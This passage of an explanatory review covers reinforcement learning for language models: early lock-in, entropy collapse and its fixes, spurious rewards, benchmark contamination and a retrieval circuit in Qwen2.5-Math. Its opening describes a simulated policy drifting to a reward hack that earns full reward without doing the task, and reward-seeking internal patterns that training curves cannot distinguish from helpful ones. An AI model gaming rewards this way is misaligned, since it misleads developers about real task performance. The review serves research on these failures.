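So far, the option with the highest reward has also been the one the developer wants. Geodesic simulated a case where the two differ. The policy has three options, one of which fails. It can also attempt the task faithfully, which earns 0.8 on average because it can solve only 80% of the tasks, or use a *reward hack*, which earns 1 every time without doing the task.

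With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities for the faithful solution and the hack, the policy moves to the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first, but this benefit to the developer is temporary. Once the policy chooses the faithful solution nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and that solution has almost no advantage left. The hack still has an advantage of about 0.2, so further training makes it more likely. Geodesic suggests running the simulation for longer to see the policy shift sharply towards the hack.

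Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. With small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point reached different solutions, depending on which options appeared in the first few updates. Some starting points that led to the faithful solution under exact gradients led to the hack in a fraction of the sampled runs. Making the hack rare at the start therefore lowers the risk without removing it, and longer training raises it again. By the same arithmetic, early lock-in is harmful when it keeps a model on a shortcut that earns less than a general solution, and helpful when it keeps the model on honest work that earns less than a hack.

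The same post applies the model to the reasons behind a behaviour. Suppose two internal patterns, one aimed at helping the user and the other at getting reward, produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so whichever starts out more common increases its lead. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of the two behaved differently on new tasks but had indistinguishable training curves, so a developer watching only the reward could not tell them apart.

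### An older problem in small agents

Researchers had seen early experience do lasting harm well before RLVR. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that learn to control simulated robots and play Atari games. These agents store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. In one test, they let an agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. The agent never recovered, even after collecting nearly a million more. Nikishin and colleagues call the tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*.

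A second experiment suggests that such an agent still collects good enough data, but its network can no longer learn from it. The researchers took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates for every step it took, and gave its stored experience to a freshly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance.

This suggests a simple remedy of resetting part or all of the network from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. For one Atari algorithm, resetting only the last layer raised a standard summary score from 0.380 to 0.478. On robot control, resetting a small network completely raised one algorithm's score from 501 to 656, and resetting the last three of seven layers raised another's from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, and on some tasks it then exceeded its earlier level. Emptying the buffer as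 well severely harmed performance.

The primacy bias is a useful precedent, but it differs from the hypothesized early lock-in. The primed agents had useful experience and couldn't learn from it, whereas a model that locks in early never collects that experience. Resetting weights, the remedy for the primacy bias, may not work for language models either. A language model in GRPO usually trains on fresh rollouts, with no large store of old ones to relearn from, and a reset would erase the weights it needs to produce any sensible rollout.

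### Tests in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the selection model by building language models that behave as mixtures of known policies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts written by two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran GRPO on the A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the character's name. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The same happened with a version of Gemma 27 times larger.

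A variant shows that reward can strengthen a feature it doesn't measure. One policy reasoned in English and answered A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered B questions. Training on B questions, with reward only for the final answer, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%. On A questions, which were not used in that training, the share rose from 40% to 95%, and correct answers fell from 55% to 11%.

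In these experiments, the winning policy earned more reward on the training questions, so it should win under almost any algorithm. A third experiment comes closer to a tie in reward. The researchers labelled questions by year and trained a model on transcripts from three policies: 80% came from one that answers questions up to 2024 and refuses later ones, 15% from one that stops at 2025, and 5% from one that stops at 2026. They then trained the model by reward on 2025 questions. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these correctly and so earn the same reward, but the 2025 policy, which was likelier at the start, rose to 81% of outputs. If the model began with the proportions in its training data, the ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy grew from three to one to at least about four to one. Under exact natural gradients, the ratio would have stayed at three to one and the 2025 policy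 would have levelled off at 75%. The result fits the prediction that the likelier of two equally rewarded policies pulls ahead, but the difference from 75% is small.

The next stage of the same experiment is evidence against permanent lock-in. When the researchers switched to 2026 questions, only the policy that stops at 2026 could earn any reward, and it rose to 96%. Training had favoured another policy while their rewards were tied, but this one was still available when the reward began to favour it. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, as expected, since all three policies refuse them and no training rewards an answer. These results come from a mixture of policies that the researchers designed. They describe their models as artificial and don't claim that ordinary language models consist of such cleanly separated components.

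A pattern can also become more common because it suits the training problems. In controlled experiments, *Select and Improve* (2026) started from models with a mix of reasoning strategies and trained them on two kinds of problem, in splits of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. After reinforcement learning, the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that called for it, and accuracy was nearly perfect with every split. The models had learned which strategy to use on which problem. Viewed alone, the 90–10 run could have looked as if reward was entrenching one style regardless of its merits. A rise in one pattern is therefore evidence of lock-in only if the pattern also displaces others on problems where they would have done as well or better.

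Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, looked for this in models closer to ordinary ones. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 write solutions as two recognisable styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 writes them in ordinary language. Because the formats differ, the researchers could tell which set each output imitated. They then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. The outputs converged on a single format, usually within the first pass through the problems, and this coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. (A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats.)

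Training usually converged on the format in which the model was most accurate to begin with, which was not always the most common one. One 150-million-parameter model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. This can happen in the bandit model because a large enough advantage makes up for a lower probability. The format also depended on model size. With the same pretraining data, the smaller model converged on TinyGSM code and the larger one on ordinary language, probably because the larger model was better at getting answers right without code.

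Training also settled choices that were very unlikely to have affected the reward. At first, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM wrote solutions with either single or double quotation marks around a comment restating the question. The programming language treats the two alike, but over training the model came to use one style consistently. The bandit model predicts this for two equally rewarded options, although the quotation marks may have changed along with some other feature that did affect accuracy.

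One run resembles early lock-in on a less accurate format. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data of the model that had switched to TinyGSM. The new model started with a similar mixture of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1. Its overall accuracy fell as it did so, ended below that of the other model, and got worse again near the end of training. The researchers call this a failure of reinforcement learning. The bandit model accounts for the convergence, since a common but worse option can take over early, but it also predicts that average reward never falls under exact gradients. Starting proportions alone cannot explain why two models with such similar mixtures converged on different formats. The extra pretraining data may have narrowed the gap in accuracy between the formats, or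 made one of them easier to reinforce through the shared weights. Zhao and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

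## How variety falls during training

The bandit model treats a whole answer as one choice, but a language model chooses again at every token. A long rollout can contain thousands of choices, so small changes in each one compound. Suppose a solution involves 20 real decisions, each between two options. If the policy gives both options equal probability every time, there are about a million equally likely paths. If it gives one option 90% probability at each decision, it follows the most likely path 12% of the time. At 99%, it follows that path 82% of the time, and all eight rollouts in a group take it about one time in five.

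*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in policy entropy during training, after which rollouts are nearly alike. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports it in every run that had no measures to prevent it. The study covered 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

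*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, describes a model with 4 billion parameters whose entropy collapsed as it learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Over 250 steps, its entropy, measured with natural logarithms, fell from 0.188 to 0.070. This means the effective number of equally likely choices per token fell from about 1.21 to 1.07. As the rollouts in a group became more alike, so did their rewards, and learning stalled. This is one run, and Verma interpolated the curve between logged points, so only the overall fall is reliable.

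### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues derived a formula for the change in entropy at one token position after one update:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

Here η is the step size, π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is calculated over tokens drawn from the policy, and it is positive when its two terms tend to be high together. The second term is the product of probability and advantage that also moves the logits in the bandit model. So entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages, and it rises when a rare token is better than the usual one.

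For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, where the correct token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the likely token is correct, its advantage is +0.1 and the other's is −0.9. The covariance is then about 0.036, so the update lowers entropy by about 0.036η. If the rare token is correct, entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy keeps rising only until the rare token's probability reaches 50%, after which rewarding it further lowers entropy.

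The derivation assumes small steps, no clipping, and that every token in every context has its own logit, unaffected by other updates. Real networks share weights, so an update to one token can also affect others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula with an extra factor for the size of this effect. If updates to different tokens don't interact, entropy again depends on whether advantages and log-probabilities rise together.

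Cui and colleagues tested their formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using fresh rollouts for every update and no clipping. They treated each whole response as a single action. The covariance closely followed the loss of entropy and stayed positive throughout training. It was higher on prompts that were easy for the model. One would expect a positive covariance from a decent base model, because its likelier answers are more often right.

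This test came close to meeting the formula's assumptions, but ordinary training often doesn't. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its runs contradicted the predicted link between probability, reward and entropy, and that clipping clearly affected entropy in those runs. So the formula is good evidence for why plain updates tend to reduce variety, but it can't predict the entropy curve of every training recipe.

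### Does better performance have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to performance R on held-out problems and policy entropy H:

R = b − a × e^H

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since e^H is the effective number of choices per token, performance rises by a fixed amount for each unit by which that number falls. That number can't fall below one, where entropy is zero, so the formula implies a performance ceiling of b − a. With made-up constants of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, performance would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero, so a policy that had reached 0.1 could gain only about two more percentage points.

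The researchers fitted the constants to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and predicted performance over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve. Entropy falls and performance rises quickly at first, and then both level off. A simple curve can often link two such quantities even if neither causes the other, so the forecast is more impressive than the fit alone.

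Later work found that a model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy, which is evidence against the ceiling as a general limit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting level of about 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept improving and passed that of an ordinary GRPO run, whose entropy had collapsed and whose accuracy had levelled off.

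Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy throughout training mattered more than its final value. Runs with similar entropy for most of training performed about equally well even if their entropy diverged near the end. This is hard to reconcile with a formula in which current entropy determines performance. Cui and colleagues had limited their claim to runs without intervention, and they noted that studies using other models or data from other policies had found different patterns. They attributed the performance ceiling to the loss of entropy and did not think it was inherent in reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues' experiment supports this view.

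### Which tokens and settings drive the fall

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Because rollouts are sampled from the policy, most of their tokens were already likely. Rewarding a correct rollout makes these tokens even more likely and narrows the distribution, whereas penalising a wrong rollout shifts probability from its likely tokens to the alternatives and widens the distribution.

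But penalties can also reduce variety when they fall on tokens that were already rare. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy under true rewards to the suppression of incorrect reasoning paths. The two explanations are compatible in principle, since a penalty's effect depends on how probable the penalized token was, but they disagree about which effect is larger. Jin and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they changed the weight of positive-advantage tokens and found that this controlled entropy.

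Clipping, which limits how far updates can move a token's probability, also affects variety. A trainer usually splits a batch of rollouts into smaller portions and updates the policy after each one. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, so the updates become *off-policy*. Under the usual limits, a token in a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen 20% from its value at sampling, and a token in a wrong rollout stops once its probability has fallen 20%. The upper limit restrains rare tokens most. A token that starts at 1% stops at about 1.2%, while one that starts at 80% can reach 96%.

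The upper limit therefore tends to reduce entropy by holding back rare tokens that led to success, while the lower limit tends to preserve it by protecting rare tokens that appeared in failures. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller changes to the lower limit. Letting probabilities shrink by 28% produced the worst entropy collapse of any clipping setting they tried, and limiting the decrease to 12% preserved more entropy than the usual limit.

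Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch from one to four. More updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under a higher upper limit. Reusing rollouts therefore amplifies entropy changes in either direction. The extra updates raised reward on the training problems but improved average accuracy on unseen mathematics problems by less than one percentage point. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy fell by nearly 90% with GRPO, which went through each batch twice, and by considerably less with RLOO, a similar algorithm that made one update on each fresh batch.

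Narrow training data also made the collapse worse. Jin and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that the less varied ones led to lower entropy. The loss in performance was sometimes small, though. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

The loss of entropy also spread beyond the training task, as one would expect when the same weights process every prompt. Jin and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about each next token of the prompts themselves. The training data contained only mathematics, but uncertainty fell on both mathematics prompts and, by less, instruction-following prompts. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers. Before training, it gave correct responses clearly higher probabilities than incorrect ones, but GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. Early lock-in would be harder to escape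 in such a model, because its confidence is a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

The number format used in training can also cause entropy to collapse. Many systems round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format, before comparing old and new ones. Rounding errors are equally common in both directions, but they don't cancel out. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio of probabilities by 1.105 and an error of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.905, which average to 1.005. Tokens therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, and both effects reduce entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly in a run where it had been collapsing. They suggest that some collapses in earlier studies may have been artefacts of this kind.

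### Entropy bonuses and clipping limits

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds α times the entropy to the objective. Each update then pushes towards a flatter distribution at every token position as well as towards reward. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of their study, found that an α of 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously later in training. In two runs of the search agent, Verma found that a small bonus failed to stop the collapse and a large one eventually filled the outputs with incoherent text.

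A fixed bonus of 0.001 helped in Jin and colleagues' runs, but the usable range is clearly narrow. Verma argues that the pressure on entropy changes during training while a fixed bonus does not, but goes too far in concluding that no fixed bonus can work. The bonus that kept entropy near its starting level avoids this problem by adjusting itself. It applies only when entropy is below a target, and its strength grows while entropy stays there and shrinks once entropy recovers. Petrenko and colleagues note that an exact bonus also uses a lot of memory, because the trainer must keep the logits of the whole vocabulary at every position.

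DAPO raises only the upper clipping limit, from 20% to 28%. This lets rare tokens in correct rollouts gain more probability, without adding a reward for randomness. The change prevented the collapse and even raised entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs, but only delayed the collapse in Verma's. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise out of control in some DAPO runs, including one with a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. The effect of the 28% limit thus depends on the model, the task and the software.

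To correct this, Petrenko and colleagues proposed ADAPO, which adjusts the upper limit during training. The limit rises by a twentieth, to a maximum of 32%, when entropy is below its starting value, and falls by a twentieth, to a minimum of 20%, when entropy is above it. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO.

### Changing the push on particular tokens

The covariance formula suggests a more selective remedy. If a few tokens with very high covariance cause most of the fall, the trainer can restrain only those. Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Clip-Cov randomly selects a few tokens whose covariance lies in a high range and drops them from the update. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the original settings drop only two tokens in every 10,000. KL-Cov keeps all tokens in the update but adds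 a KL penalty for those with the highest covariance, using the policy's previous version as the reference model. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also applied KL-Cov to two tokens in 10,000.

These small interventions can control entropy, which suggests that a tiny share of tokens strongly influences it. According to the same researchers' *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the training framework they used, their approach beat GRPO by 2.0% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

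When Verma combined Clip-Cov with DAPO's upper limit, the search agent's entropy settled at around 0.73, then declined slowly to about 0.64 by step 750. This was the only version of the agent whose entropy neither collapsed nor exploded. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 5.6 and 8.4 percentage points on two sets of questions. But each set had only about 36 questions, and Verma estimates the margin of error at that size to be 16 points either way.

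*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much worse outcome. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped presenting final answers in the required format. Nearly all rollouts were failing by then, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Restraining updates can slow a policy's decline, but it can't restore successful rollouts after the policy has stopped producing them.

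Jin and colleagues hold tokens with positive advantages responsible for the fall in entropy, and their method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, changes how much those tokens count in the loss. Lowering their weight slows the rise in probability of tokens from successful rollouts and leaves the penalties for failure in place. They report that this controls entropy while keeping performance competitive. However, the policy also learns new methods from successful rollouts, so a lower weight on all of them slows the learning of a rare general solution as well as a common shortcut.

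REPO, a family of methods from Petrenko and colleagues, avoids this by treating rare and common tokens differently. It replaces each token's advantage with

A(a) − β × (log π(a) − average log π)

where the average is over tokens drawn from the policy. In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and with β set at 0.1, the rare token's advantage rises by 0.20 and the common token's falls by 0.02. A rare success then gets a stronger push and a rare failure a weaker penalty. The researchers show that one version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it needs only the probability of the sampled token and so avoids the extra memory. A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, the controller eventually reverses the correction.

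The version that Petrenko and colleagues tested kept entropy steady and beat GRPO on AppWorld and on competition mathematics. When they trained Qwen-3-8B on one of these tasks and then on the other, models trained first with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained first with REPO or DAPO still had enough variety to learn it well. A policy can therefore lose variety it needs for later training without the loss showing in its score on the first task.

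Their best result on AppWorld nonetheless came from a method with no entropy control. RLOO, with one update per batch and the more precise number format, solved 79% of the standard test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Much of the benefit of entropy control may therefore come from repairing damage done by reused rollouts and rounding. However, reusing rollouts lets the trainer collect data and update the policy at the same time.

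### High entropy is not the same as useful exploration

All these remedies aim to raise or hold policy entropy, but the average over all tokens can stay the same while the model loses variety in the decisions that matter. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens with 20 even choices between two methods, those choices contribute only 0.02 bits to the average. A model could stop varying its methods entirely, and slightly more varied wording would keep the average unchanged. A low average can also leave plenty of variety. At the 0.070 nats that Verma recorded after the collapse, a 500-token output would still have the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ equally likely versions, though most of these could differ only in wording.

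Added randomness can also do harm. If a bonus gives senseless tokens a combined probability of just 0.1% at each position, about 86% of rollouts with 2,000 tokens will contain at least one. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to uniform bonuses for this reason. Because vocabularies are so large, a general push towards randomness can favour unlikely and unsuitable tokens. Many positions in a long solution also contain only formatting or connecting words.

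Their alternative gives a bonus mainly where the model is undecided among plausible tokens. It ignores unlikely tokens and gives a position more weight when the remaining tokens have similar probabilities or the top two are close. It also adds a penalty if entropy at these positions falls too far below its starting level. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, taking the most common of several answers to each problem. It scored 41.6% on average, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for a method that adjusts the strength of a bonus but not where it applies. Without the weighting by position, the score fell to 38.3%.

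The advantage nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues measured the average accuracy of single answers, which was 32.7% for their method and 32.4% for the adjustable bonus. They also don't claim that their method finds the tokens that determine a solution. A model may be uncertain between two words that lead to the same approach, and it may be certain at a point where another approach would have been better. A bonus that favours existing uncertainty does little for an option to which the policy already gives almost no probability.

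Total entropy can be a poor guide to performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the ranking of training methods by entropy did not match their ranking by performance. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method, DAPO. Jin and colleagues found that the relationship between entropy and performance also depends on the task. As they trained a model on mathematics, its average accuracy on programming problems correlated with entropy at −0.89, while the correlations for the mathematics tests were much weaker and differed in sign.

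The best level of entropy may also change during training. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which alters how clipping treats a token's gradient, found that high, stable entropy helped early on and a gradual decline helped later. In one run where entropy had begun to drift upwards, switching to a setting that lowered it improved performance further.

The evidence for the hypothesis's third claim is therefore strong if variety means the spread of token probabilities, and weaker if it means the number of different methods. In their 2025 version, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between entropy and the variety of short word sequences in the model's answers, so the text tended to be more repetitive when entropy was lower. But two solutions can share most of their phrases and still use different methods.

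## Memorised answers and other shortcuts that reward brings out

Entropy doesn't show which method a model has come to use, or whether that method is good. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which the reward contains little or no information about the right answer. If a behaviour becomes more common under such a reward, the model could probably produce it before training.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems. After 300 updates, its accuracy had changed as follows.

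| Reward | Which rollouts earned it | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those matching a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Each rollout with 50% probability | +21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | +13.8 |

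For the incorrect labels, the researchers kept only the training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that gave that wrong answer. They suggest this helped for two reasons. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so much of the working behind them is sound. A rollout also has to present a readable answer to match any label, so the reward favours well-formed solutions.

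The gains did not carry over well to newer problems or other models. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the model was pretrained, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points with every reward except ground truth. Models from two other open families, Llama 3 and OLMo2, mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

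### How a random reward can change a policy

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a random reward pushes each token's probability up as often as down, and the average advantage is zero. Most of the rewarded rollouts may be correct, but then most of the penalised ones are too, so their correctness doesn't explain the random-reward result.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. Once a token's probability has risen more than the usual 20% above its starting value, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones. Once it has fallen more than 20% below, clipping does the reverse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and their effects roughly balance. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit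 of 68% can take effect, and clipping can cancel only downward pushes. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that were already very likely.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code for one run, and in the other two they made only one update per batch, so that no probability could move far enough to be clipped. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 updates. Repeats with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, apparently by chance.

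*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this explanation. It derives a bound on the contribution of clipping under random rewards and concludes that clipping gives the model no meaningful learning signal. It argues that clipping lowers entropy and makes the policy more confident, which does not by itself make it more accurate. The paper also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and cites experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. How often random rewards improve a model is therefore still disputed. In both accounts, though, clipping concentrates probability on behaviour that is already likely. This would raise accuracy only where the likely behaviour is also the better one.

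### What became more common

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answered problems by writing a Python program and then predicting its output, because it could not run code. Shao and colleagues found such programs in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in ordinary language. Training with either random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards they tried, 58% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from language to code.

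The researchers could get much of this improvement without any training. When they made the model begin its answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. When they gave a format reward only to answers without Python, the reward no longer improved the model. Rewards based on incorrect labels still helped under the same restriction, so writing code can't be the whole explanation.

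This is good evidence for the hypothesis's second claim, that reward strengthens what the model already produces. It gives little evidence that the strengthened behaviour is harmful, since the answers with code were more accurate. With ground-truth rewards, the share of answers with code also rose at first, but then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language, so an informative reward could still bring out a method that had become less common.

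Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version of the model, had the opposite problem. It wrote code in 92% of its answers, and those answers were right only 40% of the time, compared with 62% for answers in ordinary language. In the runs where the model successfully changed its approach, 94% of the gain came from problems on which it switched from code to language. So a model can move away from a method it initially uses in more than 90% of rollouts, at least when it still samples a better one fairly often.

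Some of the reported gains may also reflect a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, compared with a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's question, substantially lowered the model's score before training. Most of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several papers of this kind, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not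 reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Benchmark answers in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to *contamination*, meaning that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems and their solutions during pretraining. To check for this, they gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

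On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions word for word and got 2% of the answers right. It completed 20% of the questions from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. This matches Shao and colleagues' results, where uninformative rewards helped much more on the 2024 problems. Word-for-word completions are hard to explain except by memorisation, so they are strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data.

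To test whether leaked answers caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen before. Each was a random expression with 5 or 10 steps, and the answer was often a long decimal. The model would almost never match such an answer exactly, so they gave partial reward for getting close. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best score from 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

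Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the benefit of random rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment rules out one alternative, that a model with strong mathematical ability will improve under any reward. But besides being new, the problems they tested involve only arithmetic, and they put the typical probability of a token in the model's 10-step solutions at about 50%, a level at which, by their own calculation, clipping has almost no net effect. A random reward might fail on such problems only because the model is unsure of its answers, and it might succeed on any problem where the model is confident, whether from memory or skill.

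Shao and colleagues also found some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not only recalling answers. It stayed accurate on common benchmark problems when they changed the numbers, but it stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. The model had probably learned a way of handling familiar kinds of problem as well as some specific answers.

### A retrieval circuit in Qwen2.5-Math

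If Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had the answers, it is unclear why it scored only 49% at first and why rewarding wrong answers helped. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that such training switches the model from working problems out to retrieving stored answers. They looked for this switch inside a model that Shao and colleagues had trained with uninformative rewards.

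Their first clue was *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of one half, and 10 if every token gets one tenth. Over 150 updates with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high.

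Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, because the model got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that had learned to solve more of these problems would also give the correct answers higher probabilities, and training on wrong answers could easily damage its general use of language at the same time.

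Yan and colleagues then used *path patching* to locate the switch. In this method, the experimenter runs two versions of a network on the same question and copies the activations at one point in the first version into the same point in the second. If the second version then behaves like the first, the information at that point accounts for the difference between them. The researchers copied activations from the reward-trained model into the original, one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, which process the text one after another. Each has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each position separately and is thought to hold much of a model's stored knowledge.

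Copying the MLP activations recovered much more of the trained model's accuracy than copying the attention part did. In Qwen, recovery stayed high through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. In Llama, copying recovered very little at any layer. Because recovery was also high in Qwen's early layers, this result doesn't show that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20.

Other measurements point more specifically to those layers. Yan and colleagues treated test questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and those it got right both times as stable. The model's internal processing of the two groups diverged fastest at layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier told them apart best at layer 20.

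They also converted the model's intermediate states into predicted words. When the model correctly answered 4 to one question, a signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". When it wrongly answered 3 to the same question, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, but the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4".

They infer from this that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal. To study the adaptation, they overwrote parts of each MLP's weights with average values and measured how much the model's output changed. For two of the three sets of weights in each MLP, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22, but in Llama it kept growing with depth.

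### Resetting layers and scaling neurons

A stronger test is to change the layers and see whether the gains disappear. Yan and colleagues restored the original MLP weights in some layers of the trained model and measured its accuracy on the questions they had classed as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Reward-trained | 98% | 88% |
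| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Original, with only layers 21–22 from the trained model | 80% | 32% |

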